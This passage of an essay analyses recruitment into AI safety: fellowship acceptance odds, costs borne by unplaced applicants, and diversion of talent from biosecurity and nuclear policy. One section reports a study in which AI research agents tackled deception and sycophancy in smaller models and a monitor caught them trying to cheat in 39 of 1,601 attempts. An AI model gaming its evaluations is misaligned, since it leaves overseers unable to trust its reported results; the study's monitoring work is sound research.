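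The delay matters most if human researchers can make a difference for only a short time. If they have ten more years, someone who needs three years to reach full productivity loses 30% of their potential contribution. If they have five, the loss is 60%. It may then be better to find an experienced but less gifted researcher than a brilliant student.

AI systems are taking over some of the work that newcomers used to do. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop weak ones. Some teams at frontier labs said that their way of working had changed completely in three years. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it. Most of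 the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions in its similar 2024 report held up.

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which directly compares AI systems with human safety researchers. They set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in smaller AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing results. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on several public tests. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the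 model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of AI safety research and a paper on one of the faults each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers' proposals. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that is roughly $130 in model usage, excluding computing costs, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

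The comparison favoured the agents, because they could improve their methods after seeing the results, which the people could not, and because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't present it as a direct contest. A second experiment gives more reason to doubt that human judgement will stay valuable. Thirty new runs that started from the experienced researchers' ideas reached similar scores to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so on these problems the researchers' suggestions brought no measurable improvement.

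But people had already chosen good tests for all ten faults. The team inspected examples by hand before accepting a test, and a monitor found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. On alignment problems that nobody can yet measure, an agent has no score to improve. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be so rare or so new that no test for them exists. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that its agents also outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, so the limits of what agents can do are changing. Anthropic sells the model behind these agents and gains from favourable results, but it has released the code for others to check.

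How AI agents affect the search argument depends on how the field distributes them. Suppose 1,000 researchers have enough computing power for 10,000 agents. If each directs ten, everyone produces more and the differences between them stay about the same. But if agents achieve more under a good director than under a poor one, the field does better to give 100 agents to each of the 100 best researchers. The other 900 then have little to do, and output becomes far more unequal even though nobody's ability has changed. One person may be unable to check the work of 100 agents, in which case output is limited by the number of people with good enough judgement to review results.

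This would raise the value of finding someone with rare judgement and lower the value of everyone else the search brings in. It would also make such people harder to find. Junior researchers have usually developed judgement by carrying out other people's projects, and mentors have learned who has it by watching them. If agents do that work instead, a fellowship needs to give newcomers problems that have no ready-made test, and mentors need to judge how they choose a question as well as how they answer it.

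## What the search costs those who are not placed

The fifth premise is that the gain from finding exceptional people exceeds what everyone else loses. How much an entrant loses depends mostly on how far they go before giving up. Someone who only applies loses a few hours. A fellow who finishes a programme but finds no job in the field has spent months on it, and people who leave a job to look for AI safety work may go a year or more without earning.

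Applicants are by far the largest group, but they probably don't bear most of the burden. If the 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 each spent two hours on the form, they spent 4,400 hours in total, a little more than two people work in a year. Three people who each spent a year out of work would lose more time than all 2,200 applicants. Programmes count their applicants, but none seems to count the people who have quit a job to try to enter the field.

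### Application hours

Interviewers spoke in 2026 with people trying to enter the field and with some of the organisations hiring them, and estimated how much time a single vacancy can take. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they spend 2,000 hours, 1,996 of them by people who do not get the job. Even if 90% of the applications are careless, AI-written and took almost no effort, the other 50 people still spend 200 hours. The estimate counts all the unsuccessful applicants' time as wasted, which is too harsh, because an employer can only choose well if several good people apply. But 2,000 hours is a full working year, and the estimate leaves out the later stages of hiring.

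Employers have little reason to limit the time applicants spend, since they spend far less themselves. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. The reported time employers spend on each candidate ranges from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes. At five minutes each, reading those 670 applications would take 56 hours, while writing them at four hours each would have taken 2,680 hours.

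Fellowships take less of applicants' time per place. Pivotal estimates that its application takes two to four hours and that about 3.5% of applicants get in, so applicants together spend 57 to 114 hours for each place filled. Each fellow then works about 360 hours over nine weeks. Applying for a job can take far more time. One senior professional told the interviewers about a hiring process for a post managing a small team that had eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial.

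Some employers pay for the longer tests. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a late-career applicant reports applying for 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025 and doing seven work tests, which took 27 hours in total and paid $1,510, or about $56 an hour. Paying candidates also gives employers a reason to test only people with a real chance of being hired.

### Pivotal's calculator

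Pivotal offers a calculator to help people decide whether to apply for its fellowship. The formula behind it is

value of applying = P × (F + I − A) + V − C.

P is the chance of acceptance, F is the fellowship's pay and A is what the applicant would otherwise earn during the fellowship. I is the intangible value of a place, including contacts, a route into a new career and the good the applicant hopes to do. V, which Pivotal fixes at £10, is the value of information from applying, such as practice in setting out research ideas. C is the time spent on the application, valued at what the applicant thinks an hour is worth. Pivotal's two examples are fictional, and the last row of the table is calculated from the formula.

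| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance (P) | 2% | 10% |
| Fellowship pay (F) | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Intangible value (I) | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up (A) | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Value of information (V) | £10 | £10 |
| Cost of applying (C) | £80 (4 hours) | £180 (3 hours) |
| Value of applying | £180 | −£20 |

The undergraduate should apply even with a chance of only 0.6%, about a sixth of the average. The professional's result is much less certain. It becomes a gain of £40 if the application takes two hours instead of three, and a gain of £180 with the higher pay for senior fellows (£9,500). It also depends on a guess about the intangible value, because the fellowship pays £8,500 less than the job.

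A reader who had found the low acceptance rate demotivating raised several objections. Many applicants already send out as many applications as they have energy for, so applying means giving up another application, perhaps one with better odds. The applicant should also subtract the intangible value of that alternative. An interview elsewhere teaches a lot, while rejection without feedback teaches little, and repeated rejection is discouraging. The reader also suspected that a few applicants have a good chance and most have almost none, so the average acceptance rate describes hardly anyone's chances.

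Pivotal agreed about the alternative's intangible value and said that people who find applying unpleasant can value their hours more highly. It thought the hours spent applying mattered much less than what a person would otherwise do during the fellowship, which is more than 100 times as long as the application. This is a good reply for most applicants, but it doesn't help someone who can't estimate P, which Pivotal calls the hardest input.

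Pivotal's advice on reading the result also favours applying. It tells people who feel that a "don't apply" result is wrong to follow their gut and apply, but tells people who feel unsure about an "apply" result to trust the numbers. Pivotal gains from a larger pool and thinks few people apply when they shouldn't. The formula also has no term for the other applicants. An undergraduate who attributes most of the £8,000 to the good they would do should count only how much more they would do than the person they displace.

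### Fellows who do not find a job

Fellows are paid, so whether they lose money depends on what they gave up. Suppose an engineer earning $12,500 a month takes a ten-week place at MATS. They give up about $29,000 in salary and receive a stipend of about $11,500, so they lose about $17,000 before counting free housing and meals. A student who would otherwise have worked part-time earns more from the fellowship. Both also leave with skills, contacts and often a paper.

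It is harder to say how much of this keeps its value outside the field, because nobody has tracked the earnings of fellows who leave. The closest measured parallel is the postdoc, a temporary research job after a PhD. Like fellows, postdocs do supervised research for modest pay, and far more people want permanent research posts than can get them.

*The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) followed 10,402 people who received biomedical PhDs in the United States between 1980 and 2010. About 80% started in a postdoc, and they spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years in one. During the first four years their median salary was $44,724, compared with $73,662 for people who went straight into other work. Ten years after the PhD they still earned about $12,000 a year less. Over 15 years, former postdocs working in industry earned $239,970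 (21%) less than colleagues who had skipped the postdoc. The loss was 17% in government, non-profits and university research posts off the tenure track.

Ten years after the PhD, only 27% of former postdocs held a permanent or tenure-track research post, and the share was 21% in the most recent cohorts. Kahn and Ginther controlled for ability and background as well as they could, but their figures are still correlations. They think the true loss may be larger, because the people who chose postdocs had slightly stronger academic records.

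The losses in these three sectors were 2.5 to 3.1 years' average income for about four and a half years of training. At that rate, a ten-week fellowship would cost six or seven weeks' pay, and two years of consecutive fellowships would cost more than a year's pay. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that the danger comes mainly from taking several fellowships in a row.

Knowing why the loss lasts so long helps identify which fellows are at risk. *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2023) used the same surveys to compare people's work as postdocs with their work in later jobs. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly did basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry did. The worse the match, the lower the later salary. Former postdocs earned 16% less than others in industry, but 16% more in university research jobs off the tenure track. Kahn and Ginther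 found a loss in those university jobs too, and the results differ partly because the two teams assigned people to sectors differently.

If the same is true of fellowships, people who run machine-learning experiments lose little by returning to a technology company, because companies want those skills. Someone who has spent a year on AI treaties or abstract alignment theory would lose more. Researchers disagree about whether a postdoc improves people's odds of getting the job they wanted. Diethorn and Marschke estimated that a postdoc makes a tenure-track research job 21 percentage points more likely. But *What's another year*, a study of PhDs across science and engineering, found no significant advantage among recent graduates, fewer than 20% of whom reached the tenure track with or without a postdoc.

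### Leaving a job to try

People who leave a job give up a salary without getting a stipend. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, Dan MacKinlay models this choice as a bet. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough to take six months off to look for AI safety work.

Suitable openings come up at random, r times a year on average, and each application succeeds with probability p. Searching costs Alice c a year. A new job would be worth s a year more to her than her old one, after adding up the change in salary, the donations she would stop making and the value she places on the work itself. She discounts the future at a rate d, so a success is worth s/d today. A year of searching therefore brings an expected gain of r × p × s/d at a cost of c, and the attempt is worthwhile if

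p > (c × d) / (r × s).

MacKinlay puts the cost of Alice's six months at $25,000, or $50,000 a year. Suppose that 24 suitable jobs come up each year and that d is one-third, a high rate that might suit someone who expects AI to change the world soon. Suppose also that a new job would pay Alice $60,000 a year less and end $15,000 of donations, and that she values her direct work at $100,000 a year. Her net gain s is then $25,000 a year, a success is worth $75,000, and she breaks even if each application has a 2.8% chance of success.

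At those odds, Alice has only a 28% chance of finding a job in six months, but searching is still a fair bet. A 28% chance of $75,000 is worth about $21,000, which is also what she can expect to spend, since she stops searching if she gets an offer. If her odds are even slightly better than this, searching is rational even though she will probably not find a job.

The result is fragile, as MacKinlay warns. If Alice's work is worth $75,000 a year instead of $100,000, s falls to zero and no odds would justify the attempt. The same happens if the person she displaces would have done a quarter as much good as she does. MacKinlay's cost of $50,000 a year is also doubtful, because it is meant to include lost pay and a senior software engineer usually earns much more. If Alice gives up $150,000 a year, she needs an 8.3% chance per application, or 63% over six months, so she should try only if she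 expects to succeed.

MacKinlay also warns that applications are not independent, because employers look for similar things. Suppose one in four people with Alice's background has an 11% chance with each employer and the rest have none. The average is still 2.8%, but the chance of an offer within six months falls from 28% to 18%. In MacKinlay's basic model, every application has the same odds, so the length of the search doesn't affect whether it is worth starting. Here it does, because each rejection makes it less likely that Alice is in the employable quarter. After three months without an offer, that probability has fallen from 25% to about 15%. She would do better to choose an early stopping date before she starts.

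MacKinlay thinks the problem is worst for people in mid-career, who have more to lose. He suggests that people whose main aim is to do good compare the attempt with donating the money it would cost. Alice's $25,000 would certainly fund something if she donated it instead of risking it on a search that could fail.

### What people who tried report

The 2026 interviews covered 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven people who run organisations or help them recruit. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. Three said they could afford the change but knew others who could not. Three had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship, but one person who had made the move described the grants as opaque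 and hard to navigate from outside.

Seven of the 18 no longer felt that going on was sustainable. Seven interviewees complained about a lack of feedback. A rejected candidate often can't tell whether the cause was a lack of skill, bad timing or a poorly worded CV, and nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for. Five of the professionals had used what they learned in projects of their own, such as consultancies or new organisations, and three more were considering it.

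The sample is too small and too self-selected to show how common any of this is. With only 18 people, a count of seven means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 64%. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article on hiring problems in AI safety, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. People who gave up and stopped following the field are probably missing. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work from those still looking.

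First-hand accounts show how long a failed attempt can last. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer describes deciding in early 2023 to help machine-learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The developer took a master's degree in Canada, mostly on scholarships, and then a government internship. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risk. They got no interviews, although officials and doctoral students kept telling them how qualified they were.

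The developer does not expect to regret the attempt. They had been burnt out as a programmer and were glad to be good at something again. They also write that it makes sense that many people have to try and fail for some to help with AI. This is the search argument, made by someone who was not successful. So at least some entrants would try even if they knew the odds, although the developer learned them only by failing.

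Not everyone feels free to make that choice. In the discussion under *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a post by someone who had spent seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, one commenter said they had seen people made to feel uncommitted for not quitting their work or studies, including some whose whole family would have been in financial difficulty if they had quit. Another commenter had worked full-time for five years without a salary and spent most of their savings, which they found acceptable because they did not expect to need the money once advanced AI had arrived. In MacKinlay's model, someone with this belief has a very high discount rate, which should make them more reluctant to spend money on a career that pays off later. But the belief can also make people more willing to spend, if they stop caring about their savings. They will need those savings if they are wrong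 about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Whether entrants know the odds

Entrants can agree to bear these costs only if they have a rough idea of their chances. Programmes advertise job figures for their alumni, whose chances are not the same as an entrant's. Pivotal's acceptance rate is more useful, but it measures the chance of getting a seat, not of getting a job afterwards. Someone about to resign cannot learn from any of these figures how likely they are to be working in AI safety two years later. MacKinlay concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether the current failure rate is healthy or wasteful without data on success rates and on how much candidates differ.

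Recruiters' messages can make this worse. Another commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* described how student groups and introductory materials urge people into AI safety careers because so few people work on the problem, and how the newcomers' applications then keep failing. Someone told that the field needs more people will reasonably conclude that it needs them. A programme that relies on the search argument should tell newcomers that it needs many people to try and expects to turn nearly all of them away.

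People tend to be optimistic about their chances even where better information exists. *Chasing the academic dream* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2022) surveyed doctoral students at 56 American chemistry departments and found that they overestimated their own and their peers' chances of a tenure-track job. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group how many past graduates of each department had found academic posts. An earlier version of the paper, *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (2020), reported that the group's beliefs and career preferences had changed a year later, but their careers had not changed after two years.

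According to UMass Amherst, Ganguli and her colleagues suggested that students that far into their training may find it hard to switch, and that personal stories might affect them more than statistics. In an interview, NEPM's *'Overly optimistic'* (2022), Ganguli also pointed out that a postdoc can help chemists get jobs in industry, so some who carried on may have been right to. Publishing the odds may therefore not reduce the number of entrants much, but it would let them make a more informed choice. It would probably have the most effect on people who have not yet left a job or enrolled in a degree.

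Pivotal worries that a low average acceptance rate puts off strong candidates who underrate themselves. Publishing separate odds for different kinds of applicant would reduce that risk. Suppose a tenth of applicants have already published research and 20% of them get in, compared with 1.7% of the rest. The average is about 3.5%, which is far too low to guide the first group and about twice the true rate for the second. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* asks employers for similar candour, and objects to advertisements that urge people to apply without the listed qualifications when almost nobody gets in that way.

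The comments on the same post include a proposal for first-stage forms that take less than 15 minutes and don't ask for a CV. In the interviewers' example, 500 people would spend 125 hours on such a form at 15 minutes each. If the employer then asked the best 50 for a four-hour application, the total would be 325 hours instead of 2,000. An easier form would attract more people, but with three times as many applicants the total would still be only 575 hours. The employer would lose some strong candidates at the first stage, though long applications also predict performance only moderately well.

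Giving feedback would take programmes more time, but not much more. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 480 people who reached MATS's last stage in summer 2026 without an offer would take 80 hours, or two weeks of one person's time, and MATS already has scores for them. One organisation in the interviews has tried sending the same feedback to everyone rejected at a given stage, which takes even less time. In the version of Alice's case where three in four people like her have no chance, an early, honest warning could save each of those three up to $25,000.

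A score from one programme is only modest evidence of ability. With a screening accuracy of 0.5, an applicant with an average score has a 7% chance of being among the best tenth, compared with 10% for an applicant chosen at random. For an applicant who scores two standard deviations below average, the chance is about 0.4%. A programme could therefore tell its lowest scorers that they should keep their jobs, and tell those in the middle that their score is very weak evidence.

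## What other catastrophic-risk fields lose

A wide search can hurt other catastrophic-risk fields as well as the people who try to enter AI safety. Someone who spends two years trying to get into AI safety might otherwise have worked on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. A funder who cares about all of these risks has to subtract the lost work from whatever AI safety gains.

### The loss as a product

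Attracting people to AI safety harms another field only if three conditions hold together. The entrant would otherwise have worked in that field, their job there now stays empty or goes to someone weaker, and the missing work was worth something. For N additional entrants,

loss = N × d × q × v.

Here d is the share of entrants who would otherwise have taken a job in biosecurity, nuclear policy or another risk field, and q is the chance that the job then stays empty or goes to someone weaker. The last factor, v, is the average value lost in those cases. The field loses all the work the entrant would have done if the job stays empty, but only the difference between the two people's work if a weaker person takes it.

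Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign brings 1,000 more entrants into AI safety, and that 3% of them, or 30 people, would otherwise have taken jobs in other risk fields. In six cases the employer finds nobody else, in 12 it hires someone a quarter less productive, and in the other 12 it hires someone just as good. If a typical employee produces one unit of work a year, the other fields lose six units from the empty jobs and three from the weaker hires. Work is lost in 18 of the 30 cases, so q is 60%, and the average loss in those cases, v, is half a unit. The total loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9 units a year.

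A loss of nine units, though small relative to 1,000 entrants, is large for a small field. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a post by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on catastrophic biological risks. If that group lost all nine units, its output would fall by nearly 6%.

Everyone in the example is typical, an assumption that a defender of the search argument should not accept. If research output has a heavy tail, the output of the people who leave other fields does too. Suppose one of the 30 would have produced 20 units a year in biosecurity, and a typical person takes the job instead. The loss from that departure is 19 units a year, about twice the loss from the other 29 combined.

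The loss also ends if the person comes back. If an entrant gives up on AI safety after six months and then joins a pandemic-preparedness group, that field loses half a year of their work. The loss is permanent if they stay in AI safety or give up on both fields.

### What entrants would have done instead

No programme seems to have asked its applicants whether they would otherwise have worked on another catastrophic risk. The closest evidence is the optional question that 17 MATS fellows answered in 2023, for which MATS reported the alternatives as a technology company, independent study and unmentored research. Even if none of the 17 had been heading for another risk field, a sample that small is compatible with a true share as high as 16%, five times the figure in the example. Clay, who compiled *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, had not analysed what the roughly 600 alumni it covers would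 otherwise have done and was looking for collaborators to do so.

Some people do seem to move into AI safety from other catastrophic-risk fields. MATS encourages applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in biosecurity and nuclear policy, among other fields. One of the research managers for AI governance at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, is a nuclear non-proliferation specialist who used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency. But someone like that may bring AI policy knowledge of inspections and treaties that the field lacks, and may have had little choice about leaving if the money in nuclear policy had run out.

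Because the other fields are small, a modest error in d matters a lot. If 1% of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would otherwise have worked on reducing catastrophic biological risk, that is 22 people, or 14% of that field's current full-time workforce. At 0.1%, it is two people. Nobody has the data to distinguish these cases, although adding one question to an application form would help.

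### Whether biosecurity is short of people

The second factor depends on whether employers in the other field can find someone else. People who know biosecurity have opposite impressions of this. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that the primary constraint is a lack of people and that readers need no background in biology. An opposing claim is that each technical post draws 50 or more qualified applicants.

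That second claim is hearsay. It comes from *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, a question posted on LessWrong by an engineering undergraduate who wanted to know whether it was true. The student found at least 300 applicants per position on every LinkedIn vacancy they checked, and inferred a ratio of 50 qualified people to one job. LinkedIn's counts do not separate qualified applicants from the rest, and someone who applies for 20 jobs is counted 20 times. A nearly identical question on another forum applies the same ratio to laboratory and computational biology instead of engineering, but its writer had only "heard" the figure.

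Better evidence comes from vacancies. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025. Of these, 44 were open to people with no experience, and at least 144 to people with less than five years. The board is selective, and its experience labels show whom employers would consider, not whom they hired. One young job-seeker guessed that only five or ten of the entry-level posts open at any time would suit someone without a doctorate. Several of the best-known biosecurity fellowships require a graduate degree or years of professional experience.

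Both impressions can therefore be right. Small organisations with urgent work may struggle to find a microbiologist, a former congressional aide or an experienced engineer who can contribute immediately, while turning away dozens of recent graduates. AI safety employers report much the same. The value of q may be close to zero for a student who chooses AI safety, because someone equally inexperienced would take the biosecurity job instead, but it could be high for a person with ten years in government or manufacturing.

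GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about global catastrophic biological risks, advertised about 15 kinds of job at ten organisations in July 2026. Five kinds were in operations or administration. The newsletter listed openings for a chief operating officer at the grantmaker Sentinel Bio, specialists in respiratory protection, and engineers at a start-up that vets users of AI models.

Biosecurity also lacks people who can train others. The Centre for Effective Altruism staff member has helped to launch and scale nearly three mentored research programmes, and found that mentors' time was the main limit on all of them. Newcomers add little in either field if nobody can supervise them, so the shortage means biosecurity loses less when AI safety recruits beginners and more when it recruits people who could soon mentor.

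### Nuclear policy is short of money

Nuclear policy has more willing people than it has money to employ. The MacArthur Foundation gave the field about $100 million from 2015 to 2020, and by its own estimate supplied around 45% of the philanthropic money for non-governmental work on nuclear issues. It announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and made its last grants over the next three years.

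Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that the exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, after counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. That soon looked optimistic, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few months later, along with a charitable fund that had planned to give nuclear work about $10 million a year. Longview was left with about $500,000 to allocate in 2023.

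The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on interviews with 68 grantees, experts and funders, reports that a few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers found it hard to establish themselves. These are the impressions of people who had just lost their largest foundation funder, but the competition for grants since then is consistent with what they described.

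The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders, finished its first open call in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications and 12 grants, worth $5.44 million in total. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* adds that the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million. At the average grant size, that is about 150 projects, so the consortium funded roughly one in 12. Carnegie Corporation of New York says the call welcomed early-career applicants and people new to nuclear policy, though most of the money went to universities and established institutes.

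Nuclear policy has many fundable projects waiting for money, so a person who chooses AI safety instead rarely leaves a job empty. Somebody else does the work, or nobody does because there is no salary for it. The field loses at most the difference between what that person and the next candidate would contribute, and it may lose nothing if the job would have disappeared a year later. An exception would be someone who could bring in new money or persuade a government to fund the work.

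The value of the work itself is harder to estimate. Before MacArthur left the nuclear field, outside evaluators concluded that its largest recent project there, on reducing the world's reliance on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, was not on course to meet its long-term aims. They warned against treating this as a verdict on the rest of the field.

The shift towards AI is much clearer in money than in people. Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion in 2026 across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk, more than 180 times what the nuclear consortium awarded in its first round. None of the five teams Coefficient Giving was hiring for is dedicated to nuclear weapons. But this imbalance isn't an argument against wide recruitment, because funders would have made the same choice if half as many people had applied to AI safety fellowships.

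### ERA's turn to AI

A programme can also redirect people into AI safety by dropping its other fields. ERA, formerly the Existential Risk Alliance, has run a summer fellowship in Cambridge since 2021. Its fellows worked on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security and extreme climate change until 2024, when the programme narrowed to AI safety and governance.

When asked in an online discussion, ERA gave two main reasons for dropping the other risks. The first was that good mentors were easy to find locally, because the University of Cambridge had an AI safety laboratory and a centre for research on the future of intelligence, and ERA's own office housed other AI safety projects. ERA gave more weight to the second reason, the record of its alumni. Four of the six alumni whose stories it had published were doing AI safety projects. ERA admitted that this was little evidence about fellows from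 other fields, but took it as a sign that newcomers could have an impact sooner in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate.

ERA's former research manager for AI governance was not persuaded. This person recalled that the AI fellows were considerably more senior on average, some with several years of work experience, so they would have done better in any field. There were also many more of them, which matters if one counts success stories instead of success rates, and AI jobs had multiplied over the previous year. As for local strength, the Cambridge centres had been there all along, and one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, covers many kinds of risk and was just as good a reason to stay broad.

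A second former manager, who had supervised the climate fellows, pointed out that there had only ever been seven. Five had taken part the previous summer, and only three of those five had been available for work for more than three months. The manager also reported that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other fields had since taken jobs or doctoral offers in AI risk. With groups this small, 75% may mean three people out of four, but it is still the most direct evidence of diversion in any of these cases. It could mean that AI was drawing away people whom ERA had recruited for something else, or that they would have moved to AI anyway and the other field lost little when their track closed.

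The climate manager thought ERA's strongest argument was that junior people can find far more jobs in AI safety than in most other risk fields, though ERA had barely mentioned this. But they doubted this made the AI fellowship more useful. Many AI fellows might have found similar jobs without ERA, as some rejected applicants had, or might have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone only slightly worse. Fellows in other fields had usually been less committed to working on catastrophic risk beforehand, so the programme may have changed their plans more. On balance, the manager leaned towards supporting the switch, without much confidence.

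ERA has since partly reversed this narrowing by setting up a separate fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub on biological risks that AI makes worse. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week first cohort, open to people from policy, biology, public health or machine learning. *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, a listing by the engineering-biology consortium EBRC, describes a ten-week round starting on 6 July 2026. Three of ERA's 16 research managers work on this programme. But the main fellowship's call for winter 2027 lists only AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety, and ERA has not brought back its nuclear or climate tracks.

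### Whether a gift for AI research is a gift for anything else

How much another field loses when an exceptional person chooses AI safety depends on whether they would have been exceptional there too. Suppose quality in each field is log-normal with s = 1, as before, and let r now stand for the correlation between the logarithms of a person's quality in the two fields. Under the screening formula, people in the top 1% for AI safety produce 9.2 times the average there. The same people would produce on average 2.1 times the average in biosecurity if r is 0.3, and 6.3 times if r is 0.8.

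So if a unit of work is worth the same in both fields, and these people would have held biosecurity jobs that now stay empty, the loss to biosecurity cancels 23% of AI safety's gain from them when r is 0.3, and 69% when r is 0.8. The search argument is strongest for people whose gift is specific to AI, since no other field could have made as much use of them. It is much weaker for people who would excel anywhere, because moving them is worthwhile only if their new work is more valuable than the work they leave.

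Nobody has measured r, but employers' requirements give some idea of it. Abbey, in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, writes as a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which also funds much of AI safety's training. She lists four defences that her colleagues think could greatly reduce the worst biological risks, whatever the pathogen:

- protective equipment such as masks
- physical barriers and sterilisation that stop germs from spreading inside buildings
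- early-warning systems that can detect an unknown pathogen
- vaccines and drugs that can follow quickly once an outbreak starts

She advises building biosecurity programmes in places with many biologists and physical engineers relative to software and machine-learning engineers. Someone with a rare feel for how neural networks behave has no obvious advantage in designing masks.

An AI researcher's talent would carry over quite well, however, to work on AI's contribution to biological risk. MATS's *SecureBio AI* describes a research group that studies how AI could help someone misuse biology and builds tests of whether models can provide that help. The group asks for both skill with language models and knowledge of biosecurity from applicants who want to build the tests.

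Management skills and judgement transfer most easily between catastrophic-risk fields. In its 2026 hiring round for at least ten grantmakers and generalists, Coefficient Giving assessed candidates for its AI and biosecurity teams in one process, and most of the roles required no deep technical expertise. Each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Someone who joins the AI governance team is unavailable to the biosecurity team, which needs almost the same abilities. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* calls for founders, chiefs of staff, people who have worked in government, and people who understand supply chains. AI safety also lacks several of these kinds of people.

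Other catastrophic-risk fields probably lose most when AI safety recruits founders, managers and policy people, and least when it recruits gifted machine learning experimenters. Most AI safety fellowships select for research ability, which limits the harm they do to biosecurity. Founder tracks like the one MATS opened in autumn 2026 may fix a shortage in AI safety, but they compete more directly with other fields for the same people.

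### Biosecurity tracks within AI safety programmes

People also move in the other direction, because several AI safety programmes have started training them for biosecurity. SPAR added biosecurity to its spring 2026 round of more than 130 projects. MATS opened a biosecurity track in its autumn round, which began on 28 September, and lets people apply to more than one track. Pivotal Research ran its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship from 3 August to 2 October, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The fellowship paid £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks, provided mentors from biosecurity organisations such as Blueprint and SecureBio, and accepted people with no experience of biology. Pivotal was also hiring research managers for AI safety and biodefence.

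These tracks cost less than new organisations would, because the offices, application systems and reputation already exist. They can also reach applicants who came for AI. A strong biologist who would never have heard of a small biosecurity course might find a biosecurity track on the MATS application form. If that happens often enough, biosecurity could gain more researchers from AI safety's huge applicant pool than it loses to AI safety.

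So far, biosecurity has gained less from the exchange than AI safety has. Abbey noted that most existing programmes deal with the overlap between AI and biology, and that few teach the four general defences or work only on biosecurity. Pivotal comes closer, with projects on disease detection and safer buildings as well as AI. The new tracks also draw on the same few mentors. If a biosecurity expert supervises a MATS fellow instead of a doctoral student already heading for the field, biosecurity gains the fellow but may lose the student.

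Rejected applicants could be a larger source of newcomers. MATS rejected about 2,000 applicants for summer 2026 without putting them on the waiting list. If 1% of them later took up work on catastrophic biological risk, the field would gain 20 people, an eighth of its present workforce. That is about as many as it would lose if 1% of all applicants had been diverted from it. No programme reports how many rejected applicants make that move. Some rejected ERA applicants found AI work, and others presumably go back to what they did before.

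AI safety programmes could easily use rejection emails to point applicants with laboratory, logistics or public-health experience to biosecurity courses and vacancies. They should not send every rejected applicant there, since many would only join the graduates already competing for junior posts.

### Urgency against the size of the field

Some people would accept the diversion even if it were large. Pivotal introduces its main fellowship by arguing that AI may be the most consequential technology humanity builds. Coefficient Giving believes that timelines to transformative AI are shortening and that there may be only a few years to make it go well. On this view, delaying a biosecurity career is acceptable because somebody can fill the gap later, whereas a researcher who reaches AI safety after the critical period would be too late to help.

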